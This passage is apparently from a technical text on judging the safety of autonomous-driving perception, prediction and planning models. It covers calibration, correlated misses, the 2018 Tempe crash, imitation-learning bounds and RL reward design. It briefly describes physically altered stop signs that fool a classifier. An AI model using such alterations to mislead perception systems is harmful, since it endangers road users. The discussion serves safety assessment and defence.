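A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. In the example from *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), 70 out of 100 detections with a score of 70 per cent should be correct. To measure the mismatch, Beemelmanns and colleagues sort detections into $B$ bins by score and compute

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,\big|\bar s_b - \pi_b\big|$$

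where $\bar s_b$ is the average score in bin $b$, $\pi_b$ the fraction of its detections that are real, and $w_b$ the bin's share of all detections. Training often leaves scores too high. The test data then show detections with an average score of, say, 0.9 that are real much less than 90 per cent of the time.

The lidar detector had a calibration error of 15.5 per cent on ordinary nuScenes data. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced this to 1.9 per cent with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed precision for each class. When they corrupted the sensor data, the uncalibrated error rose to 22.5 per cent and the recalibrated error to 7.1 per cent, nearly four times its previous value. Their own method, which also accounts for how unfamiliar an object's features are, reduced the error on the corrupted data only slightly further, to 6.9 per cent.

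Calibration holds on average, over detections like those in the calibration data. A detector can be calibrated overall while its scores are too high for children and too low for cars. Recalibration also hardly changes the detector's ability to find objects, since it only adjusts the scores of existing boxes.

A detector may output no box at all for a pedestrian it misses. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a lidar detector on 6,019 nuScenes frames. In 15 per cent of the frames, it missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead. Using each frame's highest detection score to identify these failures worked worse than chance, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more high-scoring objects. Separate monitors that use the network's internal state did somewhat better, but when the best of them was set to catch 95 per cent of the frames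 with such a miss, it also raised an alarm on 76 per cent of the frames without one.

### Errors that persist across frames

Whether misses are independent or correlated already makes a large difference to the chance of missing a pedestrian in all five images, and the difference grows in a longer approach. Suppose a car has 15 frames, or 1.5 seconds, before it must start braking, and the detector again misses 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 15 is $10^{-15}$, far below the budget of $10^{-4}$ per encounter. If the detector sees a given pedestrian in every frame or in none, the chance is still $10^{-1}$, a thousand times the budget.

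A real detector is likely to fall somewhere between the two. Let $q$ be the share of pedestrians whom it cannot see at any point in the encounter, and let it miss the others independently in a fraction $r$ of frames. Then

$$P(\text{miss in one frame}) = q + (1-q)\,r, \qquad P(\text{miss in all 15}) = q + (1-q)\,r^{15}$$

A detector with $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.091$ misses 10 per cent of frames and 1 per cent of encounters. One with $q = 0.0001$ and $r = 0.0999$ also misses 10 per cent of frames, but only 0.01 per cent of encounters. The two get the same benchmark score, although the first has a hundred times as many failed encounters. Reducing $r$ improves the published score but does almost nothing to help a detector meet the encounter budget, because that depends on $q$.

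Even if the car needed three detections in 15 attempts before braking, the chance of getting fewer than three would be only about $10^{-11}$, assuming each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss.

Motro and Ghosh explain that assuming independent misses is unrealistic because a detector tends to repeat a mistake when it gets almost the same input again. The assumption can cause a vehicle's software to discard a real object. In their KITTI example, a lidar detector lost a distant car for three time steps, probably in part because the car's black surface absorbed the laser light. A tracker that assumed independent misses, each with a 5 per cent probability, would have cut the estimated probability that the car existed from 99.9 to 11 per cent. Allowing for persistent failures kept it at 87.5 per cent.

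Kaul and colleagues found much longer gaps. A system combining camera and lidar failed to match a vehicle ahead in its own lane for 38 consecutive frames of nuScenes, or about 19 seconds at two annotated frames a second. The system found only about 60 per cent of labelled cars at the threshold they used, but if its misses were independent, the probability of 38 in a row would still be below $10^{-15}$. Some of these misses could be badly placed boxes, since the test rejects any box more than two metres from the labelled centre. A planner might cope with a box slightly outside that limit, but repeated location errors are also correlated.

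*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* asks whether finding an object in 59 of 60 frames should count as a failure. A single isolated miss is usually harmless, but a detector that misses each pedestrian in one frame out of 60 has the same score as one that finds 59 pedestrians in every frame and never finds the sixtieth. The test report should therefore give the distribution of the longest run of misses per encounter and the number of pedestrians detected too late for the car to brake. Frames from the same encounter are not independent, so 15 frames from each of 30,000 encounters provide 450,000 images but at most 30,000 independent trials.

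### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses errors on a held-out calibration set to attach a guarantee to a model's output. Suppose a developer wants to widen pedestrian boxes so that 90 per cent of them cover the whole person. With 99 calibration pedestrians, the developer sorts the margins needed to cover each one and widens new boxes by the 90th smallest. A new pedestrian then fits inside the widened box with at least 90 per cent probability, even if the detector's internal scores are unreliable. The guarantee does not cover pedestrians the detector misses.

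Conformal risk control extends the idea to misses. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if the detector fails in calibration encounter $i$ at threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the average over $n$ encounters. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and the expected failure rate in a new encounter is then at most $\alpha$. Taylor and colleagues apply the same formula to the fraction of objects missed per image. For encounters and a budget of $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the second term alone requires at least 9,999 calibration encounters, and with that number the detector could not fail in any of them. If some pedestrians never get a box at any threshold, the budget may be unattainable.

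The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and new encounters. It does not give 95 per cent confidence that the threshold chosen from one calibration set meets the budget. The black-box test of the whole car does provide that confidence, so it needs about 30,000 clean encounters rather than 10,000. The guarantee also does not ensure equal protection for each type of pedestrian.

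The critical assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have come in any order without changing their joint probability. Random draws from one fixed pool satisfy it. Successive frames from a single encounter do not behave like random draws, so the encounter is a better unit than the frame. Weather also breaks the assumption, because fog may be rare in the calibration data and then last for an entire trip. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) states that the guarantees fail once the distribution shifts. Some versions correct for shift, but the correction depends on how far the new conditions differ from the old, which developers rarely know.

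Taylor and colleagues instead calibrated a separate threshold for each weather condition, which brought the miss rates back within the 20 per cent limit. This method requires the car to identify the current weather condition, but their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

### Deliberately altered objects

People can also change an object's appearance so that a network misreads it while a human still recognises it. This works because the network relies on some visual patterns that matter little to people. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a stop sign so that a classifier misread it in 84.8 per cent of video frames recorded from a moving car. They tested only a sign classifier, whereas a complete driving system could also use a map or other sensors.

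Ordinary test data will probably not reveal a perception model's weakness to deliberately altered objects, because nobody has altered the objects in them. An attacker chooses which object to alter and where, so a failure rate measured on random traffic does not estimate the risk. The alteration stays on the object as the car approaches, so errors in successive frames are strongly correlated. Assessors need a separate test with altered objects and should repeat it after retraining. A pass applies only to the kinds of alteration they tested.

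### What pretraining and sensor fusion change

In self-supervised pretraining, a network might learn to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled driving images before it learns to detect pedestrians from a smaller labelled set. It can therefore train on far more night scenes and unusual objects than annotators could label, which may make it less sensitive to distribution shift. Developers still have to measure that benefit on the finished detector, using a labelled test set. The final training stage also still relies on a fixed list of classes and on labels that contain errors.

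Sensor fusion changes the information available to a perception model. *SAMFusion* (2025) combines cameras with additional active sensors. Compared with earlier methods, it improved pedestrian detection at 50 to 80 metres by up to 34.85 per cent in daylight and 17.03 per cent at night. In the same experiments, existing combinations of lidar and ordinary cameras performed significantly worse in fog and snow than in clear conditions, partly because airborne particles scatter the laser light back.

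Fusing camera and lidar data can reduce false tracks without reducing missed ones. On nuScenes, the camera-lidar system that Kaul and colleagues tested produced 3,440 false car tracks, while two lidar-only systems produced over 36,000 each. But it missed 3,865 real car tracks, slightly more than either of the others. All three systems used the same score threshold, though their scores aren't quite comparable, so a lower threshold for the fused system might have led to fewer misses but more false tracks.

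Redundant networks can fail together, just as redundant sensors can. For that reason, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that adding networks does not necessarily reduce the very large amount of data needed to test for rare failures. Testers have to count the encounters in which all the networks fail together.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, is an unusually detailed record of a perception failure and the decisions around it. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras, was travelling at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel.

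The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
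| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

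A test that checked only whether the sensors had detected an object at the pedestrian's position would have recorded a success for most of the approach. The changing labels were harmful because the prediction software ignored the object's earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

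The car was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up, so a correct forecast at that point could still have prevented the crash.

The braking design then removed another chance to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator received no alert when the suppression began. The system was also designed not to use the maximum permitted braking merely to reduce the impact speed if that braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

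Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB criticised Uber for disabling this protection without fully replacing it.

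The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for most of the final six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It also faulted Uber for removing the second operator from its test vehicles, rarely checking how operators behaved and having an inadequate safety culture. The sequence began with the misclassification, but much of the failure was in how Uber had designed and supervised the system around it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake as hard as permitted to reduce the severity of impacts it couldn't avoid. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving and put a second operator back in the car.

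## Judging predictors and planners trained on recorded human driving

Prediction and planning follow perception. Developers can train models for both on the same recordings, because a log of a human drive contains what other road users and the driver did next.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo network that forecasts road users' motion and plans the car's own path. The team trained it on 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The network takes in five seconds of recent motion, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and generates the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users at once. The team turned it into a planner by briefly fine-tuning it to output only the car's own path along a given route. Recordings of other people's driving also helped with planning. A version that had never trained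 on the car's own path could still forecast it, and ten miles of this observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles demonstrated by the safety drivers.

A network that predicts and plans well on recorded driving can still be much less reliable as a planner than as a predictor. If it wrongly forecasts that a cyclist will turn, the cyclist still rides straight on, and the next input corrects the forecast. A planner works in closed loop, so its errors affect its next inputs.

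### How small errors compound

Plain imitation, also called behaviour cloning, trains a policy only on situations that the human drivers got into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved for such a policy:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*$ is the human driver's policy. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the human, averaged over the situations in the human's own runs.

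The bound follows from two worst-case assumptions. The chance that the policy leaves the human's path at some point in the run is at most $T\epsilon$. Once it has left, it may get every remaining step wrong, which adds up to at most $T$ bad steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), the chance of leaving is at most 0.1 and the number of bad steps is at most 100, so the bound is 10 bad steps per run on average.

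A policy with a low error rate on recorded human driving can still make many errors when it drives itself. If it goes wrong on the first step in 10 per cent of 100-step runs and never recovers, it averages 10 bad steps per run, although its average error rate over the 100 recorded steps is only 0.001. If the same chance of going wrong is spread evenly over the run and the policy still never recovers, it averages about 5 bad steps.

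Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy drives, an expert states what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and retrain. They repeat this many times, so the data come to include the policy's own mistakes. For a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

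$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$ and the same numbers, this gives 0.1 bad steps instead of 10.

That hundredfold improvement depends on favourable assumptions. The policy must keep its error rate at 0.001 in the messy situations it creates, which is harder than achieving 0.001 on clean human driving. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant that does not grow with $T$ but could easily exceed 0.1. Finally, $u$ depends on how easily an expert could recover from the error. It is small for a slight drift within the lane, but if the policy fails to brake for a child two metres ahead, $u$ may be close to $T$, which brings the bound back to about 10.

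### When the penalty for long runs disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation need not suffer from long runs. They train the policy by maximising the log-probability of the expert's actions. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

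In this formula, $J$ is a reward, so higher is better. $R$ is the largest possible total reward for a run, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training could choose from. The length of the run does not appear because the proof counts the runs in which the policy ever departs from the expert, and each such run can lose at most $R$, however long it is.

The conditions are that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, the total reward stays bounded as runs get longer, and the policy shares its parameters across time steps, as driving networks normally do. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the expert also acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length. Human drivers are inconsistent and react to things that the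 sensors did not record, so a real driving network is unlikely to meet the conditions exactly.

The two results are compatible because Ross and colleagues start from a given error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues start from a given number of recordings. Suppose that only collisions count, so $R = 1$, and that the policy's collision rate per encounter may exceed the human's by at most $10^{-4}$. Even with two candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 350,000 recorded encounters. A network with millions of parameters has far more candidates, which raises the number required.

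Steering and braking bring a further difficulty, because a learned policy never matches a continuous steering angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control systems in which small disturbances die out on their own, yet a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. These are worst cases. In Foster and colleagues' experiment with a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, longer runs did not worsen the imitator's performance. An assessor therefore can't predict from theory how fast a particular planner's errors will grow, so someone has to let the planner drive and measure them.

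### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match a driver's actions by relying on something that correlates with them but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a fundamental problem for imitation. The best-known driving example, which *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the inertia problem, is a policy that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

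Training on recorded driving encourages a policy to repeat its previous action. Suppose a recorded car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, and the driver pulls away at the last of 300 decisions. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver's action 299 times out of 300, but in use it would never leave the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this habit as a widespread form of causal confusion in policies that see a history of observations.

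More recordings of the same kind do not help much, because they contain the same misleading pattern. The usual score, error on recordings, does not reveal the problem either. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, note that causally confused agents have a low error on recordings but drive poorly. Codevilla (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that cloned policies could perform complex manoeuvres in unfamiliar simulated environments but generalised poorly around moving objects, partly because they had no causal model.

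An assessor can check whether a policy relies on the wrong cues by changing a scene in a way that should make driving easier. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly removed other vehicles from simulated scenes. The policies drove worse, which suggests that they had been using those vehicles as cues for something else. The team also trained simple classifiers to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from a policy's internal activations. In near-collisions, information about the relevant vehicle often appeared too late. Editing the activations to correct a wrong forecast made the plan decoded from the network safer.

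Causal confusion still has no general solution. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tested its solution only in simplified settings. Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another form. The general alternative, used in DAgger, is to keep asking an expert for the correct action, which is expensive.

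### What human recordings leave out

Most recorded driving is uneventful. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, used data that was 91.8 per cent lane keeping, 5.2 per cent turns and 3 per cent lane changes. Good drivers also stay near the middle of their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car returning to the middle after drifting away.

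Crashes are rarer still. At the illustrative human rate used in the risk budget for pedestrian braking, Waymo's 447,000 hours would contain about 0.07 severe or fatal injuries. If a pedestrian steps into the lane once in 1,000 hours, the dataset has around 450 such encounters. These would have to cover children and adults, day and night, and every approach speed, so a policy may have only a handful of examples of any one combination. The recordings also never mark an outcome as bad, so a near miss counts as correct driving if that is what the human did.

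### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting benchmarks usually let a model submit several possible paths for each road user, often six, each with a probability $p_k$. Let $d_k$ be the average distance between forecast $k$ and the path the road user actually took. Two common scores, both of which Baniodeh and colleagues report, are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k d_k, \qquad \text{wADE} = \sum_k p_k\, d_k$$

The minADE is the error of the best forecast, regardless of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model makes six forecasts for a child who then runs into the road. One forecast, with a probability of 2 per cent, predicts that she will run and is off by 0.2 metres. The other five predict that she will stop and are off by 4 metres. The minADE is an excellent 0.2 metres, and it would be the same if the model had given running a probability of 98 per cent. A planner that received the 2 per cent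 forecast might well not slow down.

The probability-weighted score separates the two cases, at 3.9 and 0.3 metres, but it rewards overconfidence. If children in this situation stop 60 per cent of the time and run 40 per cent of the time, a model that gives exactly those probabilities averages about 2.0 metres, while a model that is certain they will stop averages a better 1.7. Neither the log-probability of what happened nor a calibration check like the one for detectors has this flaw.

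Another common measure is the miss rate, the share of road users for whom no forecast ends close enough to the true position. It also ignores the forecasts' probabilities. A version of mean average precision uses them, and it averages over types of movement, such as turning left or standing still, so that straight driving doesn't dominate the score. None of these measures gives extra weight to a pedestrian who is about to enter the car's lane.

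Scores also depend on computing power. When Baniodeh and colleagues drew between 8 and 1,024 sample paths per scene and grouped them into six forecasts, the error fell as the number of samples rose. The relevant error is the one measured with as many samples as the car's computer has time to draw.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

Open-loop testing compares a planner's path with the one the human drove. Closed-loop testing lets the planner drive in a simulator. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) scored planners both ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. All scores run from 0 to 100.

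| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules for following the car ahead) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned, does not see the car's own speed) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (simulates and scores several IDM paths) | 42 | 92 | 93 |

PDM-Open's inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users. It still had the best open-loop score. In one scenario it took the same lane as the human, then extrapolated its own small errors and left the road. The rule-based planner stayed on the road but got a poor open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human.

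*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reasonably objects that the reacting traffic also follows IDM rules, which might favour an IDM planner. That can't explain much of the gap, because IDM scored nearly the same when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

Guan and colleagues give structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. An open-loop test covers only the situations that the human driver reached, and it often penalises a choice that differs from the driver's but is equally valid. Other road users in the test do not respond to the plan. A closed-loop result also depends on details that recordings lack, such as the controller that turns the planned path into steering.

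Newer open-loop scores check the planned path for collisions, road edges and progress, and they predict closed-loop results much better than distance from the human path does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for the same planners on different benchmarks. For seven planners, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. The seven pairs listed in the paper give about −0.14, and neither value can be distinguished from chance. For eight planners, the correlation between the newer NAVSIM score and the closed-loop score was 0.90.

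Only eight planners were compared, and some still ranked differently in closed loop than on NAVSIM. SafeDrive had the best collision sub-score and ranked third overall on NAVSIM, but fell to fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Across the eight planners, the closed-loop score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the collision sub-score, compared with 0.83 for the progress sub-score. The collision correlation was low partly because those sub-scores differed so little, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5. A closed-loop driving score also combines safety with progress, so an assessor who wants to know about collisions needs them counted separately.

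### More data and larger models

Studies disagree on whether more recordings make a planner drive better. Naumann and colleagues trained a camera-based network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its open-loop error kept falling, but more and more slowly. They estimate that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5 per cent improvement about 273,000. Their estimates had tended to be optimistic. A larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, 63 per cent less data.

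In closed-loop tests on two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic, the distance between departures from the road stopped improving after only 256 hours of training data. It stayed at around one kilometre, which at 100 km/h means a failure about every 36 seconds. Neither a larger planning component nor altering the training images to look more like the simulator removed the plateau.

Baniodeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that closed-loop failures fell steadily as training compute grew, across 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They argue that earlier studies found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared different designs, while theirs changed only the scale. That doesn't explain the result from Naumann and colleagues, who also kept to one basic design. Differences in the set-ups are a more likely explanation.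 The Waymo network received the positions of road users, and at every step it drew 128 candidate paths and chose one near the consensus, with an adjustment for progress. The NVIDIA network produced a single path from the current simulated camera images.

Waymo counts a run as a failure if the car collides or if it travels a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver did. A falling total is therefore good evidence of more human-like driving, but weaker evidence of fewer crashes. To support a safety argument, the trend would have to hold for collisions alone, in the scenarios that the safety requirement covers.

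### Corrective data, closed-loop training and rewards

An easy way to supply the missing recoveries is to shift the car sideways in a recorded scene and add a path back to the lane as the right answer. Simchowitz and colleagues give this some theoretical support by proving that plain imitation can avoid severe compounding of errors if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the normal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies this kind of exploratory data. But a model trained this way learns only the recoveries that somebody thought to add. In the nuPlan experiments, neither altered data nor closed-loop training was enough for learned planners to match rule-based ones.

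Another remedy from the same theory is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time and so has fewer chances to react to its own errors. This reduced the compounding of errors in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, but on the road it also delays the response to new hazards. At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, and a car at 17 mph travels six metres before it can respond to a child who has just appeared.

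Closed-loop training lets the policy drive in a simulator and rewards it for staying close to human behaviour over the whole run. It can also include an explicit reward for safety. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested these options at Waymo with over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their combined method maximises the expected reward plus a weighted imitation term:

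$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of human recordings and $\lambda$ sets their weight. The reward penalises only getting too close to other road users or the road edge, and the policy learns the rest of its driving style by imitation. The table gives the share of ten-second scenes in which policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data collided or left the road.

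| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38 per cent fewer failures than closed-loop imitation, which is the paper's headline figure, and 55 per cent fewer than plain imitation. Over all scenes, adding the reward did not improve on closed-loop imitation, and the car covered less of its route. The benefit was therefore concentrated in the hardest scenes, where human examples are scarce.

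The other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded paths and could not react. When Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. Closed-loop imitation had 6 such collisions in 40 failures. The simulator therefore caused some of the measured failures, and these count more heavily against the policy that departs further from the recording.

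Training with a reward after imitation is now common, but the method in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) instead corrects the planned path while the car is following it, to deal with stalling, abrupt braking and paths that lead towards a predicted conflict.

Jeon and colleagues more recently compared plain imitation with reward-based training. In their simulator, the imitation policy improved little after about 20,000 recorded scenes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on no more than 10,000 scenes had far fewer collisions and covered 99 per cent of the distance to its goal. Early in training, its internal activations held clearly more information than the imitation policy's about where other vehicles would go. Most of that advantage had disappeared by 10,000 scenes, so the low collision rate is not good evidence that the policy had become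 better at forecasting other traffic.

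## Judging policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), nobody supplies the right action, so engineers have to specify what they want from the car through the reward, the simulator or limits on the training. An assessor has to examine these as well as the finished policy.

### One training loop for a motorway merge

Engineers usually write an RL task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and the discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything needed to predict the next one. A driving policy only receives partial observations of this state, because it cannot observe what other drivers intend or what is behind a lorry.

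Take a policy that merges from a slip road onto a motorway as a lorry approaches. It observes its own speed, the remaining length of the slip road, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Training repeats the following loop:

1. The simulator places the car on the slip road with a new arrangement of traffic.
2. Ten times a second, the policy assigns a probability to each combination of steering and acceleration. The software draws one, and the simulator moves every vehicle. The run ends after ten seconds or at a collision.
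3. The software adds up the reward, here +1 per metre of progress and −1,000 for a collision.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates the total reward to be expected from each state. The actual total minus this estimate is the advantage $A_t$.
5. An update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of 180. Merging ahead of the lorry covers 210 metres, which gives an advantage of +30. Waiting and merging behind it covers 150 metres, which gives an advantage of −30. A run that collides after 60 metres has a total reward of −940, which gives an advantage of −1,120.

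Most of the driving policies discussed below learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in *Apollo World* (2026), the objective stops increasing once an update has made a good action 20 per cent more likely.

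### Practising crashes

*Apollo World* adds RL after imitation because the imitation losses do not directly penalise collisions. With RL, a collision lowers the score of the actions that led to it, without injuring anyone.

The policy also practises recovering from dangerous situations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of one planner that start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play, in which copies of a policy also control the other simulated road users, slowed down and steered back into the lane. The version trained by imitation drifted off the road. This is only one example, but it fits the theory of compounding errors.

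Simulation can also produce many more rare encounters. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, an Apple experiment that used self-play to train a policy on 9,500 years of simulated driving. If pedestrians stepped out once in 1,000 hours, that would include about 83,000 such encounters, compared with about 450 in Waymo's recorded driving. Developers can also make conflicts more frequent. The truck-software company PlusAI, for instance, describes telling 60 per cent of its simulated drivers to change lanes at once.

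### A limit on the average

A designer who penalises collisions has to decide how many metres of progress one collision is worth. A constrained Markov decision process avoids that choice by treating collisions as a separate cost $c_t$. As Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe it, the policy maximises reward while its expected total cost stays below a threshold $d$:

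$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

If $c_t$ is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision per merge, and the safety requirement can set $d$ directly. A common training method raises the collision penalty while this probability is above $d$ and lowers the penalty when the probability is below $d$.

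The limit applies to an average, so it does not exclude a rare disaster. Suppose $d$ is one collision per 1,000 merges and a motorcyclist is approaching in one merge out of 1,000. A policy that hits every motorcyclist and nobody else meets the limit. Measuring severity by impact speed does not solve the problem, because one crash at 100 km/h per 10,000 merges gives the same average cost as one bump at 1 km/h per 100 merges.

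Designers can set separate limits for motorcyclists and other vulnerable groups, or limit the probability of a severe crash directly. They still have to estimate these risks from simulated runs. If the limit is $10^{-4}$ collisions per merge, a policy that just meets it has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 merges without a collision, and a policy with ten times that collision rate still has a 37 per cent chance. Meeting the limit during training is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe enough, and the finished policy needs its own, much larger test.

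### The price of a collision

With +1 per metre and −1,000 per collision, taking a risk $p$ to gain one metre pays off whenever

$$1 - 1{,}000\,p > 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad p < 0.1\%$$

Merging ahead of the lorry gains 60 metres, so this reward favours it as long as the collision risk stays below about 5 per cent. Nobody would approve a merge with a risk near 5 per cent, though the collision penalty of 1,000 may look severe to the person who wrote it.

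In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for finding mistakes in reward design and applied them to 19 papers on RL for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information.

One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The example reward agrees on a short trip but not on a long one:

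| Length of trip | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 | −500 | 1,000 |
| 2 km | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 10 km | 0 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

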